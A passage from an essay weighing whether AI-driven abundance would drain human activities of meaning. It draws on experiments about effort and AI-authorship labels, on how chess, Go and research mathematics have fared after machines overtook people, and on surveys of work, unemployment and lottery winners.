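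Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect* summarises an analysis of many earlier studies, which found that mental effort is associated with unpleasant feelings across different populations and tasks. But unpleasant effort can still be meaningful, as Wolf's night of sewing butterfly wings was.

According to Neuroscience News' *Humans avoid wasted effort*, some researchers think the paradox rests on a mistake, because people dislike wasted effort, not effort itself. People prefer the easier option only when the rewards are the same, and by about age six, children smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy.

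If people dislike wasted effort, abundance could discourage them, because a machine could have produced nearly every result without them. This wouldn't trouble someone who wants to have run a marathon, but we can't tell from the experiments how many activities people would come to see in that way.

More recent work measures felt meaning directly. *Against frictionless AI*, a commentary by Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), describes experiments by Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht in which people found more purpose in a pointless task when it was harder. Meaning rises as a task gets harder, then falls once the task becomes overwhelming. People also found prose they had written themselves more meaningful than prose ChatGPT had helped them write, and they wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for the more polished ChatGPT-assisted version.

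These results are evidence against the view that effort matters only as a means to an end, since the harder version of a pointless task produces no more than the easier one. But Michael Inzlicht worked on the 2018 review, the experiments and the commentary, so it would be useful for other laboratories to repeat the work.

People also differ in how much meaning they get from effort. *Meaningfulness of Effort* combines five studies with 3,323 participants, including students and military veterans, and finds that the tendency to get meaning from effort is a stable trait, closely related to being industrious. People can also learn to value effort. In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, Clay, Mlynski and colleagues found that after being rewarded for trying hard, people sought out harder tasks even without a reward.

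This last result helps defenders of the equal-meaning claim who argue that people admire difficult hobbies only because they grew up in a world that rewards useful qualities. If people learn to value effort from schools and employers, children whose work nobody will need may never learn to. But parents could go on praising effort after it stopped being useful, as they already do when a child learns to juggle.

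### The same work under two labels

AI has given researchers another way to hold a product constant. They show everybody the same text, picture or piece of music, and tell some people that a human made it and others that a machine did.

People usually like a work less when they think a machine made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) found this for creative writing, even when the label said that a human had used AI as a helper. The researchers ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, and AI labels had a statistically significant negative effect in 14 of them, according to *The authenticity penalty*, an article about their research. Readers seemed to rate the writing lower because they found it less authentic, and none of the remedies the researchers tried eliminated the penalty.

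*Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* (De Rooij, 2025) pooled experiments published between 2017 and 2024. Labeling pictures as AI-made had a small effect on how people saw them and how much they liked them, and a moderate effect on the knowledge and meaning people found in them. Meaning in a picture is different from meaning in life. The size of the bias varied with age, which De Rooij takes as a sign that attitudes are changing between generations.

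The penalty for an AI label seems to come mostly from reflection. In one experiment in *Where does the bias begin?*, viewers who were occupied with a second task gave pictures labeled as human-made an average rating of 5.39 and pictures labeled as AI-made 5.27. The gap was about four times as large when viewers could think about the pictures.

Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports that Wu and Holmes asked listeners about the stories they imagined while listening. Listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when a piece was labeled as AI-composed, whether or not it was. The researchers think this is because listeners assumed nobody was trying to tell them anything.

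In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no clear penalty for naming an AI as the author. They gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories, both written by the AI model Claude. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name, differences small enough to be chance. The study was too small to detect a slight penalty, so it doesn't contradict the much larger study on creative writing.

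People also seem to penalise AI-made work more in their ratings than in what they would pay for it. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Abel and Johnson with 654 Americans. Readers rated a story lower when they thought ChatGPT had written it, but would pay just as much to read the ending. In *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 72.9 per cent of the 70 university students surveyed said they would pay more for human-made work, but they did not have to pay.

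### Human effort or a human maker

When a work is labeled as AI-made, people think both that no human made it and that it took hardly any effort. Todasco and Cesare asked their readers how long they thought the author had spent on the story. For the same 200 words, the typical guess was 148 minutes when the label named a human and 6 minutes when it named an AI.

The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes an experiment that varied effort and human or AI authorship separately. Effort raised creativity ratings for both human and AI work, but people rated even low-effort human work above high-effort AI work. Similarly, Sultana and colleagues found that signs of effort, such as videos of the process, improved the students' opinion of AI work, but the students still preferred human work.

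The review also describes an experiment with robots that drew portraits. People who watched the robots at work rated the drawings higher than people who knew only that a robot had made them, and higher than people who knew nothing about the artist and presumably assumed it was human. Watching may have made the effort visible, or people may have enjoyed watching a robot that kept looking up at its sitter.

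Todasco and Cesare found that readers who thought a story had taken longer to write also enjoyed it more, even when they knew an AI had written it. The researchers suggest that belief in the effort increased the enjoyment, but readers who enjoyed the story might equally have concluded that it must have taken a while.

People seem to reason backwards in this way about human authorship. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell unlabelled human and AI pictures apart. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6 per cent of the time. This happened with both AI and human pictures. Of the people who most disliked AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and many of them thought a human had made it. People chose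 their favourite after making all the other judgments, so some may have picked it from the pictures they already believed to be human.

The preference for a human maker helps to explain relational work, but it can't do much to rank human activities, because it would favor surgeons, chess players and people who count grass equally. Effort could distinguish between them. In the review's experiment, people rated human work that took a lot of effort higher than human work that took little. But they were rating its creativity, and they may have treated effort as a sign of quality, as Kruger's participants did with the paintings.

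That comparison may also become harder to make outside a laboratory. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 618 users of short online videos. An AI label made people think a video had taken less effort, while a human label made no difference compared with no label. Viewers apparently assume that a person made a video unless they learn otherwise. If machines made most videos, viewers might start to assume the opposite, and people who had worked hard on one would have to prove it.

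### Working after a machine

In an abundant world, people would also have to motivate themselves to do things that machines had already done. Nikolova and colleagues came close to testing this in representative surveys of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. Participants rated three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Half believed a marketing professional had written them, and half believed AI software had. Participants rated how meaningful the task was before and after, and could suggest their own slogan at the end.

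The AI label lowered the meaning of the task by only about 0.07 standard deviations. This effect was not statistically significant in either country alone, only when the researchers combined the two. The effect on behaviour was larger. About 26 per cent of participants suggested a slogan, and the AI label reduced this by 3.4 percentage points, or roughly one in eight of those who would otherwise have suggested one. Nearly all of the drop was among the Dutch. The participants never used an AI, so the experiment tests only the effect of hearing that one had done the task before them.

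Abel and Johnson found the opposite. Among readers who chose to type so they could read the end of a story, those who thought an AI had written it typed about 19 per cent more words. Typing for a reward is a different kind of effort from offering an idea unasked, which is closer to what people would do in an abundant world.

In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues ran four online experiments in which about 3,500 people did tasks such as writing an email or thinking up ideas. Those who had ChatGPT's help with the first task produced better work on it. When they then did a different task alone, their interest fell by about 11 per cent on average and their boredom rose by about 20 per cent, while people who did both tasks alone changed little. The second task may simply have felt dull by comparison,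 and the experiments were too short to show whether the feeling lasts.

Using AI can also weaken the sense of ownership that seems to be behind the IKEA effect. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group felt the least ownership of their essays, and most of them could not quote a sentence from what they had just written. The study was small, and the participants had little reason to care about their essays. Nikolova and colleagues also describe three experiments by Zhang and Amos in which people imagined doing creative work by prompting an AI or by correcting its output. People thought both would be less meaningful than doing all the work themselves, largely because they would have less control and fewer chances to use their skills.

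However, Noy and Zhang found that using ChatGPT for realistic writing tasks raised job satisfaction among 444 professionals, although the effect was gone after two weeks. Professionals may be glad to hand off writing they do only because somebody wants the document, but someone who writes poems for pleasure would gain less from doing so.

### Effort that people choose

If machines supplied everything, any effort people made would be voluntary. In most experiments, researchers assign the task. In the IKEA study, for example, participants assembled a box because researchers gave them one to assemble.

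Required effort can still be better than none. In a 2010 experiment by Christopher Hsee and colleagues, students had to wait about fifteen minutes between two questionnaires. They could hand in the first one nearby and sit, or walk to hand it in farther away. Those who walked felt happier than those who sat, even when the researchers decided who would walk. But when students could choose, many sat unless they had a small reason to walk, such as a different sweet at the other end. People may therefore get more out of effort than they expect, but still avoid it unless they have a reason. This is a practical problem for abundance, which could remove many of the reasons people have to make an effort.

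People who run ultramarathons do choose the effort, but they are a small group who presumably like it more than most, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how everybody else would feel.

People who choose to make an effort may also overrate what they get from it. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some women take an embarrassing test to join a discussion group. Those women later found a deliberately dull discussion more interesting than women who had got in easily did. They seem to have been justifying the trouble they had gone to. Someone who has spent ten years learning the cello has put in much more effort, and may overrate the result for the same reason.

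### From what people value to what is valuable

These experiments measure what people value, and people can be wrong about what is valuable. Effort did not make the discussion in Aronson and Mills's experiment any less dull. An objectivist about meaning can accept all these results and still say that a hard afternoon is no more meaningful than an easy one.

For a subjectivist, whether effort adds meaning depends on whether people care about it in a suitable way. It is not obvious that these participants did. Some might stop valuing effort if they learned that they were only using it to guess at quality or justify a decision. Others would still value it, and on this view effort does add meaning for them. On Wolf's hybrid view, the experiments can show that effort attracts people, which is half of what meaning requires, but not that effort is worth being attracted to.

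The findings matter somewhat even to objectivists. Bradford and Hurka rely partly on our judgments about cases like the man who ties his shoelaces with one arm to argue that difficulty is valuable. If people make such judgments only because hard work usually produces better things, the judgments are weaker evidence that difficulty is good in itself. The experiments on pointless tasks support Bradford and Hurka, since people found more meaning in harder tasks that produced nothing better.

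### Rankings with usefulness held constant

These experiments mostly compare two versions of one task, and they measure prices, ratings or feelings over a few minutes. None asked people to rank surgery, chess and counting grass after taking away their usefulness. But they do show that people still value some things more than others when usefulness is equal. People bid more for the box they had built, and stopped building robots sooner when somebody was taking them apart. Neither should have happened if people distinguished between activities only by usefulness. Premise 3 of the argument for the equal-meaning claim, that nothing except contribution makes one activity more meaningful than another, is therefore a poor description of how people now judge activities.

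The claim that abundance would make all activities equally meaningful might become more accurate if people value effort only because they grew up where it was useful. The small effects on meaning in the slogan experiment don't suggest that this change is happening quickly, but the participants had heard about only one machine and three slogans.

The results give less support to the idea that effort ranks activities in the familiar order. Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht made a pointless task more meaningful to people by making it harder. The same would presumably work for counting grass, so Rawls's grass counter is as much a problem here as it is for Bradford's theory.

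## Chess, Go and mathematics after machines became better

Chess players have had almost thirty years to get used to stronger machines, whereas participants in the experiments on effort spent only a few minutes on tasks they would soon forget. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Research mathematicians have faced a similar change in 2026, and many have taken it harder.

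### Chess

People still take up chess in large numbers even though their phones play it better than the world champion, and apparently they don't mind. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members, and by 2025 it had about 200 million. These are registered accounts, so they include people who quit after a game or two, and nobody kept a comparable count in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Much of the growth followed the pandemic and *The Queen's Gambit*, a 2020 television series about a chess prodigy, so machines probably had little to do with it.

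People also prefer to watch people play. Chess programs play far better than humans, but their championships draw tiny audiences. Wang, in *Mathematics in the Age of Machines*, suspects that even the best human players find such games increasingly incomprehensible, and thinks the emotions of sport are much of what makes chess worth watching. Spectators do use programs to follow human games, though. Broadcasts show a program's evaluation beside the board, so a beginner can see that a grandmaster has blundered before the grandmaster does.

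Competitive chess relies on a rule against consulting a machine during play. In correspondence chess, however, players have days to think about each move, and the international federation lets them use computers. Nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have been draws. The players still decide things such as which lines the computer should explore, but they can hardly ever beat each other.

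### Go and Lee Sedol

Go's popularity is harder to interpret. According to Japan's annual leisure survey, the number of players fell from roughly ten million in the early 1980s to between two and three million in 2015, but that decline came before AlphaGo.

Professional Go players have improved since then. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a strong program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, but it rose after programs overtook people. Professionals also tried new moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Some of the improvement is probably imitation. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that it was greatest early in the game, the part players can most easily prepare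 at home with a program. Most professionals kept trying even though they could no longer be the best.

Lee did stop. He retired in 2019, at 36, and his later explanations go beyond his remark that he could no longer be at the top. He has said that he learned Go as an art, a work that two players make together, and that playing after AlphaGo felt like consulting an answer sheet. In 2024 he told The New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game. (He had also been in a dispute with the Korean players' association since 2016, which may have made it easier to leave.)

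Karlan's remark that nobody thinks less of Usain Bolt because a fighter jet is faster does not help Lee much, because a Go program can show a professional how he should have moved, while a jet can't show Bolt how he should have run. Shin Jin-seo, the strongest player of the following years, studied with programs so closely that Korean fans gave him a nickname combining his name with the Korean term for artificial intelligence. Players who want to beat Shin have lost nothing, since he is human and they might win, but those who wanted to discover the best moves have lost a good deal, because a machine will usually find them first.

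Lee has since designed several board games.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI overtook mathematicians at proving theorems much sooner than most of them expected. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company announced that a model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. On October 6 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

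The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved in November. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude for about six weeks to prove a more general statement that implies it. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had estimated that people and AI would settle the question together around 2050.

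The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer confirmed that the proof is correct, but mathematicians had not yet worked out why it works. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, and the reader might still not understand it.

DeepTech also mentions an Italian mathematician who had worked on the hypothesis independently for nearly twelve years and rushed out an unfinished manuscript at about the same time. If Lederman is right that discoveries matter for what they bring about, this mathematician need not lose much by coming second. A correct proof that people could follow would give them an understanding they have not yet gained from the 17 million lines. But that advantage would last only until a machine wrote a readable proof.

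### Why chess is a poor guide to mathematics

Lin Lin, a mathematician at Caltech, argues in *Intelligence as Infrastructure* (2026) that mathematics is in some sense no different from chess and Go. Most mathematicians saw no need to change careers when AlphaGo won, and many experimental scientists feel just as unaffected by what has happened to mathematics. Lin thinks the difference now is that AI may soon design better versions of itself. A discouraged chess player could take up something else, because a chess program could only play chess. Someone who left mathematics because of AI might find that the same systems were already capable in their new field.

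Chess is a misleading precedent because, as Danaher pointed out, people never valued it mainly for its usefulness. Mathematicians, by contrast, could always hope that a theorem would matter to physics or engineering, and believe that without them the world would have had to wait for it.

Chess players can also start again. The day after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov could have played another grandmaster with no one knowing who would win. But a theorem needs proving only once, and research mathematicians get most of their credit for being first. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, call this an "ownership culture" and want mathematicians to give it up. They propose that departments hire less on publications and more on talks, discussion and oral examination. That would make mathematics a little more like chess by rewarding what people can do in front of others.

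Chess players also have a rule that keeps machines out. The mathematician Max Weinreich has called for something similar in universities. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has also worked at OpenAI, writes that under Weinreich's proposal, departments would reserve posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and give their AI-free papers more weight in promotions. Barak replies that nobody who cares about the applications of mathematics can ignore what AI discovers, and that it is unclear whether an AI-free paper could cite a result that used AI. Weinreich's rules would probably work, but they would come close to making research a game in Suits's sense, because they rule out a faster way to reach the theorem.

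Some mathematics already resembles chess. Wang thinks students who doubt the value of mathematical olympiads because of AI may have chosen the wrong activity to begin with, since a person had already solved every olympiad problem before any contestant saw it. Lee's retirement shows that Go can also resemble mathematical research. He treated the game partly as a field of discovery, so he lost much the same thing as the mathematicians did.

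### Lost careers and lost meaning

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. Of those who answered the question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9 per cent said their chance of doing so had fallen over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives further figures from the survey's charts. In these, 9 per cent thought their chance of staying had risen. Some 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research, against 10 per cent who felt more motivated, and 76 per cent expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job.

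Brandenberger and colleagues do not present their survey as a rigorous study. They distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to answer. But almost everyone answered before October 6, and nobody had yet heard the news about the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may well have worsened since.

About three-quarters of these mathematicians reported less motivation and about three-quarters expected a harder job market, so at least about half reported both. We can't tell from these percentages alone whether they fear losing a career or no longer see the point of their work.

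The written answers are more helpful. Many of the complaints would disappear if every respondent had a secure income for life, as everyone would if people shared the gains of AI-driven abundance. One respondent expects university administrators to spend 2,000 on AI for a professor rather than 40,000 a year on a postdoc. Others wonder how a hiring committee will know they are any good if AI can reproduce their papers, or fear that colleagues who can afford better models will publish more. Several use AI only to keep up, and one would gladly obey a rule limiting its use if the whole field adopted one. If nobody were competing for posts, they could stop using it.

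Other complaints would remain even with an income. One respondent spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and then AI immediately found a much shorter one. This person now finds such proofs "meaningless" to work on and has turned to more conceptual questions. Another compares a machine's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, which anyone can cross, trusting every plank, without ever touching the rock of the valley below. A third, whom professors had asked to check AI-generated proofs, felt insulted at being treated as a machine checker rather than a collaborator.

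A few respondents seem to have lost very little. One was relaxed about AI taking over because pushing the frontier forward was never the main point, and said "I just wanted to know". Another thinks it is inconsistent to believe that mathematics is inherently beautiful and then quit because a machine does it better. So people who loved the struggle lost a great deal to the machines, while people who wanted the answer lost much less. A subjectivist would predict roughly this, but an objectivist could say that some of these people were wrong about what made their work worthwhile.

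Mathematicians with permanent jobs are another useful comparison, because they face the same machines without the same risk to their income. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in Understanding AI, draws on conversations in Philadelphia in the summer of 2026 with more than 20 mathematicians, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors. Many were optimistic about their own work, which surprised the interviewer. But many of them expected AI to keep complementing human talent, and they spoke before that autumn's results. The article is therefore better evidence of what they expected than of how people with secure jobs cope once AI eclipses them.

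### Understanding as the goal

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint declaration on September 11, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until an ordinary graduate student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce true statements so quickly that nobody will do this work, and that people will stop passing ideas on to one another.

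Their account fits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis well, because it gave people certainty without much insight. Wang makes a similar point by imagining a machine that lays railway tracks faster than any human crew and soon covers the whole Earth with them. The tracks are useless, because somebody has to choose where a line should go. But Wang deliberately considers only a world in which machines outperform people at proof. Under full automation, a machine would also choose the routes better.

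The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but not everyone agreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, already more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians will similarly interpret what AI produces.

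Nguyen and the medallists both assume that people will have to do much of the explaining, which is probably true for now. According to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*, Tao told a Harvard audience in November that AI "still cannot write a good textbook". If AI learns to write one, students will still benefit from reading it, but people who write textbooks will no longer be doing students a service.

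Some younger mathematicians are not attracted to the job of explaining, even while it lasts. One respondent to the survey can't imagine anyone paying for it on a large scale, and suspects that most of the people who recommend it already have tenure. Another worries that mathematics will no longer be fun if people can't prove anything that AI cannot. Both could agree with the medallists about the goal of mathematics and still lose what they enjoyed, which was reaching that goal first or by themselves.

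### Understanding as a safeguard

In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Amit Sahai (2026) of the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that society will need people who understand what machines discover. He imagines an AI system that designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant based on principles no human had thought of, with robots ready to build it. Sahai would want communities of people to understand why the design works before anybody approved it. Even if the AI had proved that the plant was safe, the proof would apply only to a model of the plant, and somebody would have to judge whether the model matched the real one.

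Sahai concedes that human involvement doesn't automatically improve a technical decision, and he takes seriously the position that AI should decide. He rejects it because enormous decisions would depend on reasons that no human community understood. He wants a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematicians who can study AI breakthroughs for as long as they need. Unlike reserve surgeons, who would wait for the machines to fail, these mathematicians would have work whenever the machines succeeded.

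The argument could still hold under full automation, because a machine can't exercise human control on people's behalf. In that respect Sahai's mathematicians resemble jurors. But their work would matter only if their findings could change whether officials approved the machine's design. The argument also favors some mathematics over the rest. Somebody who understands the model behind a reactor protects other people, while somebody who studies prime numbers for their own sake mostly does not, unless the safety of something important depends on them.

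In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, the mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026) observes that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one, and concludes that people have to keep steering AI in every field. He expects there to be more of these jobs than people to fill them. The observation is a good reason to worry about losing control, but it doesn't show that human supervisors could keep it, since a supervisor who can't follow what a machine is doing may not be steering it.

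### Curiosity, teaching and the skills people keep

Barak expects mathematics to keep several purposes. He thinks education will matter as much as ever, partly because people who want to control their own destiny need to be educated. He also notes that the mathematical profession in its present form is fairly new. Fermat was a lawyer and Newton worked at the Royal Mint. Euclid and al-Khwarizmi are famous less for new discoveries than for organising what people already knew. If universities stopped paying people to prove theorems, mathematics could continue, as it did for most of its history, though mathematicians who depend on those salaries would lose them.

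Barak's case for curiosity relies partly on usefulness. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity. Number theory now underlies much of cryptography, and satellite navigation depends on relativity. Since applications can take decades to appear, Barak argues, nobody could soon verify that communities of machines were as good at curiosity as people are, so it would be unwise to replace the people. This is a good argument for caution during the transition, but under full automation machines would by definition be at least as good. Barak would then have to rely on his other claim, that curiosity-driven science is good in itself. He admits he is biased about this, but says number theory would have been beautiful even without cryptography.

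Nestor Guillen would like mathematicians to feel proud when a language model produces a new idea. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) argues that what a model produces draws on what the mathematical community has built. He cites Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge's September result about fluids. When Buckmaster announced it, he gave considerable credit to earlier ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. This pride seems reasonable for the people whose ideas the models learned from. It would be harder for a child who started learning mathematics after machines had moved far beyond human work, although people do feel proud of ancestors they never met.

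Tao, the most prominent of the 25 medallists, is more hopeful than their declaration might suggest. In his Harvard talk he said that mathematics is infinite and that people will go on exploring it. He thinks AI could also make new kinds of research possible. Mathematicians could try one method on a thousand problems and see how often it worked, much as doctors test a drug on a thousand patients. Until now they could only look at individual cases. In his post *Math 2.0* (2026), he adds that he wants AI tools to sustain the mathematical community and the role its understanding plays in practical applications.

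Tao advised students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose to get the job done. He hands most of his own coding and literature searches to AI and keeps the mathematics. Under full automation, no job would need him, so he would no longer have to give up any skill to finish one, but he would presumably still choose the mathematics over the literature searches.

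## How people fare when they need not work

Tao has a secure job that he loves, but most people don't. How much meaning they would lose under AI-driven abundance depends on how much their jobs give them now, which many surveys have measured, and on whether they could find it elsewhere. To study whether they could, researchers have looked at people who lost their jobs, won a lottery, retired or received a basic income.

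### What people say about their jobs

Survey results on work and meaning vary widely with the question asked. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), 70 per cent of American workers call paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. Susskind cites a survey of seventeen rich countries that asked adults to describe in their own words what gave their lives meaning, and only 25 per cent mentioned their work. These results are compatible, because a woman who thinks first of her children may still agree that her job matters when asked about it, and the second survey included adults without jobs.

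*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a more detailed survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. The polling organisation More in Common ran it for Julian Jacobs, a researcher at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind. Jacobs sorts workers by what they mainly value in their jobs. A third value the work itself, because it gives them purpose, lets them learn or contributes to society. Another 23 per cent mainly value the company of other people and 17 per cent the status, while only 26 per cent work mainly for pay and benefits. These shares hardly vary with income or type of job.

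Jacobs also asked how large a guaranteed income would persuade people to leave their jobs. Most would leave for their full salary, but one in five would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. Nearly one in four of those who value the work itself refused every offer. Since they are a third of all workers, about 18 per cent of everybody else must have refused too. The difference is small, so the refusals are not strong evidence that a fifth of workers love what they do. Some people may have refused because they doubted that the payments would last, or because they would be embarrassed to live on them.

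Even among people who value the work itself, most would give up their jobs for an income lower than their salary. Half would accept 80 per cent of their salary or less, while half of those who work mainly for money would accept 70 per cent or less. People may enjoy their jobs and still think they could find something better to do. Jacobs found that people attached to their jobs for reasons other than money were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something else like work if they had the income but could no longer do the job.

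### Jobs that seem useless already

Under full automation, the world could manage without anybody's work. Some workers already think it could manage without theirs. *Socially Useless Jobs*, by Dur and van Lent, uses surveys of 100,000 workers in 47 countries. In 2015, 8 per cent disagreed that their job was useful to society, 17 per cent were unsure and about 75 per cent agreed. Hardly any teachers or firefighters thought their jobs useless, but more than 14 per cent of finance managers and of people in sales, marketing and public relations did. In a British poll that Susskind cites, almost 40 per cent said their work made no meaningful contribution to the world. Some of the gap may be due to wording, since making a meaningful contribution to the world sounds much grander than being useful to society.

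About 77 per cent of workers said in the 2015 survey that having a useful job was important to them. Among these people, those who thought their own job useless were about half a point less satisfied with it on a seven-point scale, after Dur and van Lent allowed for pay, job security and other features of the job. This gap is slightly larger than the gap in satisfaction between secure and insecure jobs, and employers don't seem to make up for it with higher wages.

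This is a considerable loss, but the figures imply that people who care about usefulness and think their job is useless still rate their satisfaction at about 4.6 out of 7, which is above the midpoint. If only usefulness mattered to them, they should be much less satisfied. They are also paid, and people can be satisfied with a job that means little to them.

The survey question also doesn't measure the loss that Gans called a meaning externality, since a technician can truthfully call her job useful to society even after she learns that her patients don't depend on her.

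### The enjoyable jobs are exposed too

Studies based on 2013 estimates of how easily jobs could be automated found that the easiest to automate also tended to be the least satisfying, which suggested that machines would take the worst jobs first. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compared 417 occupations using both those estimates and ones from 2023, which account for language models. With the newer estimates, the pattern weakens or even reverses. AI now threatens to take over tasks from teachers, therapists and senior executives, who tend to find their work satisfying and meaningful.

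In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers about 171 tasks that the workers knew well, nearly all of them done on a computer. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the least exposed tasks with emotional awareness and meeting people in person. But the researchers count a task as exposed even if AI would only speed it up, so some workers may keep the tasks they enjoy and finish them sooner.

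Automation may also have little effect on meaning while people still have their jobs. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes a study of industrial robots in twenty European countries. Robot use rose nearly fivefold between 2005 and 2020, which corresponded to a fall of only 3.5 per cent in how meaningful the average worker found their job.

Someone who loses a creative job, such as designing chairs, can still do the activity, and Ranjit and colleagues' findings suggest that she would still enjoy the freedom. But she would lose her customers, her colleagues and perhaps her standing. For *AI in the Workplace* (2026), Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian interviewed 24 employees in early 2024 about a future of working with AI. Programmers and doctors feared that others would wrongly assume the AI did most of the work and think less of them, while waiters and other service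 workers expected working with AI to raise their status.

### Unemployment

The best-known study of people without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that people became apathetic. Susskind recounts that they borrowed fewer library books and stopped going to cultural events, although they had far more free time. The men walked more slowly and stopped more often in the street. Jahoda's team noticed that the women's days stayed more structured, because they still had unpaid household work that their families needed them to do.

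The Marienthal study suggests that free time does not turn people into readers. But the villagers lost their income, status and purpose all at once, and people in an abundant world would still have an income and might keep their status.

Loss of income explains only part of the harm. Susskind reports that unemployed people's well-being falls substantially even after researchers allow for lost income. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They gave some refugees paid work and others a weekly cash payment of the same value. Those who worked gained much more in psychological well-being, and 66 per cent were willing to keep working for a while without pay. This is good evidence that work gives people something besides money. But the refugees had little else to do in the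 camps, so the experiment doesn't show how work compares with a life full of choirs, gardens and friends.

Much of the remaining harm seems to come from status. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running German survey to follow long-term unemployed people as they reached retirement. These people became clearly more satisfied with their lives, although they were no more needed than before and their days were probably much the same. The main change was that nobody expected them to have a job any more. This suggests that the unemployed suffer partly because they fall short of a standard that most people around them meet, and a society without jobs would have no such standard.

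A small amount of work may be enough to prevent most of the harm. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019), in *A shorter working week for everyone*, followed more than 70,000 British adults and found that moving into a job of eight hours a week or less improved people's mental health about as much as a full-time job did. By this measure, Keynes's fifteen-hour week would be more than enough. The study doesn't show why so little work helps, though, since a small job gives people social standing as well as a reason to get up.

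### Lottery winners

Unlike most unemployed people, someone who wins a fortune can choose whether to work, and few people would think less of them for stopping. Gallup (2013) asked 1,039 American workers what they would do if they won $10 million. About two-thirds said they would go on working, most of them in the same job, and 31 per cent said they would stop. The share who said they would stop had ranged from 39 to 44 per cent between 1997 and 2005. In Israel, about 90 per cent of workers in surveys from 1981 and 1993 said they would continue working.

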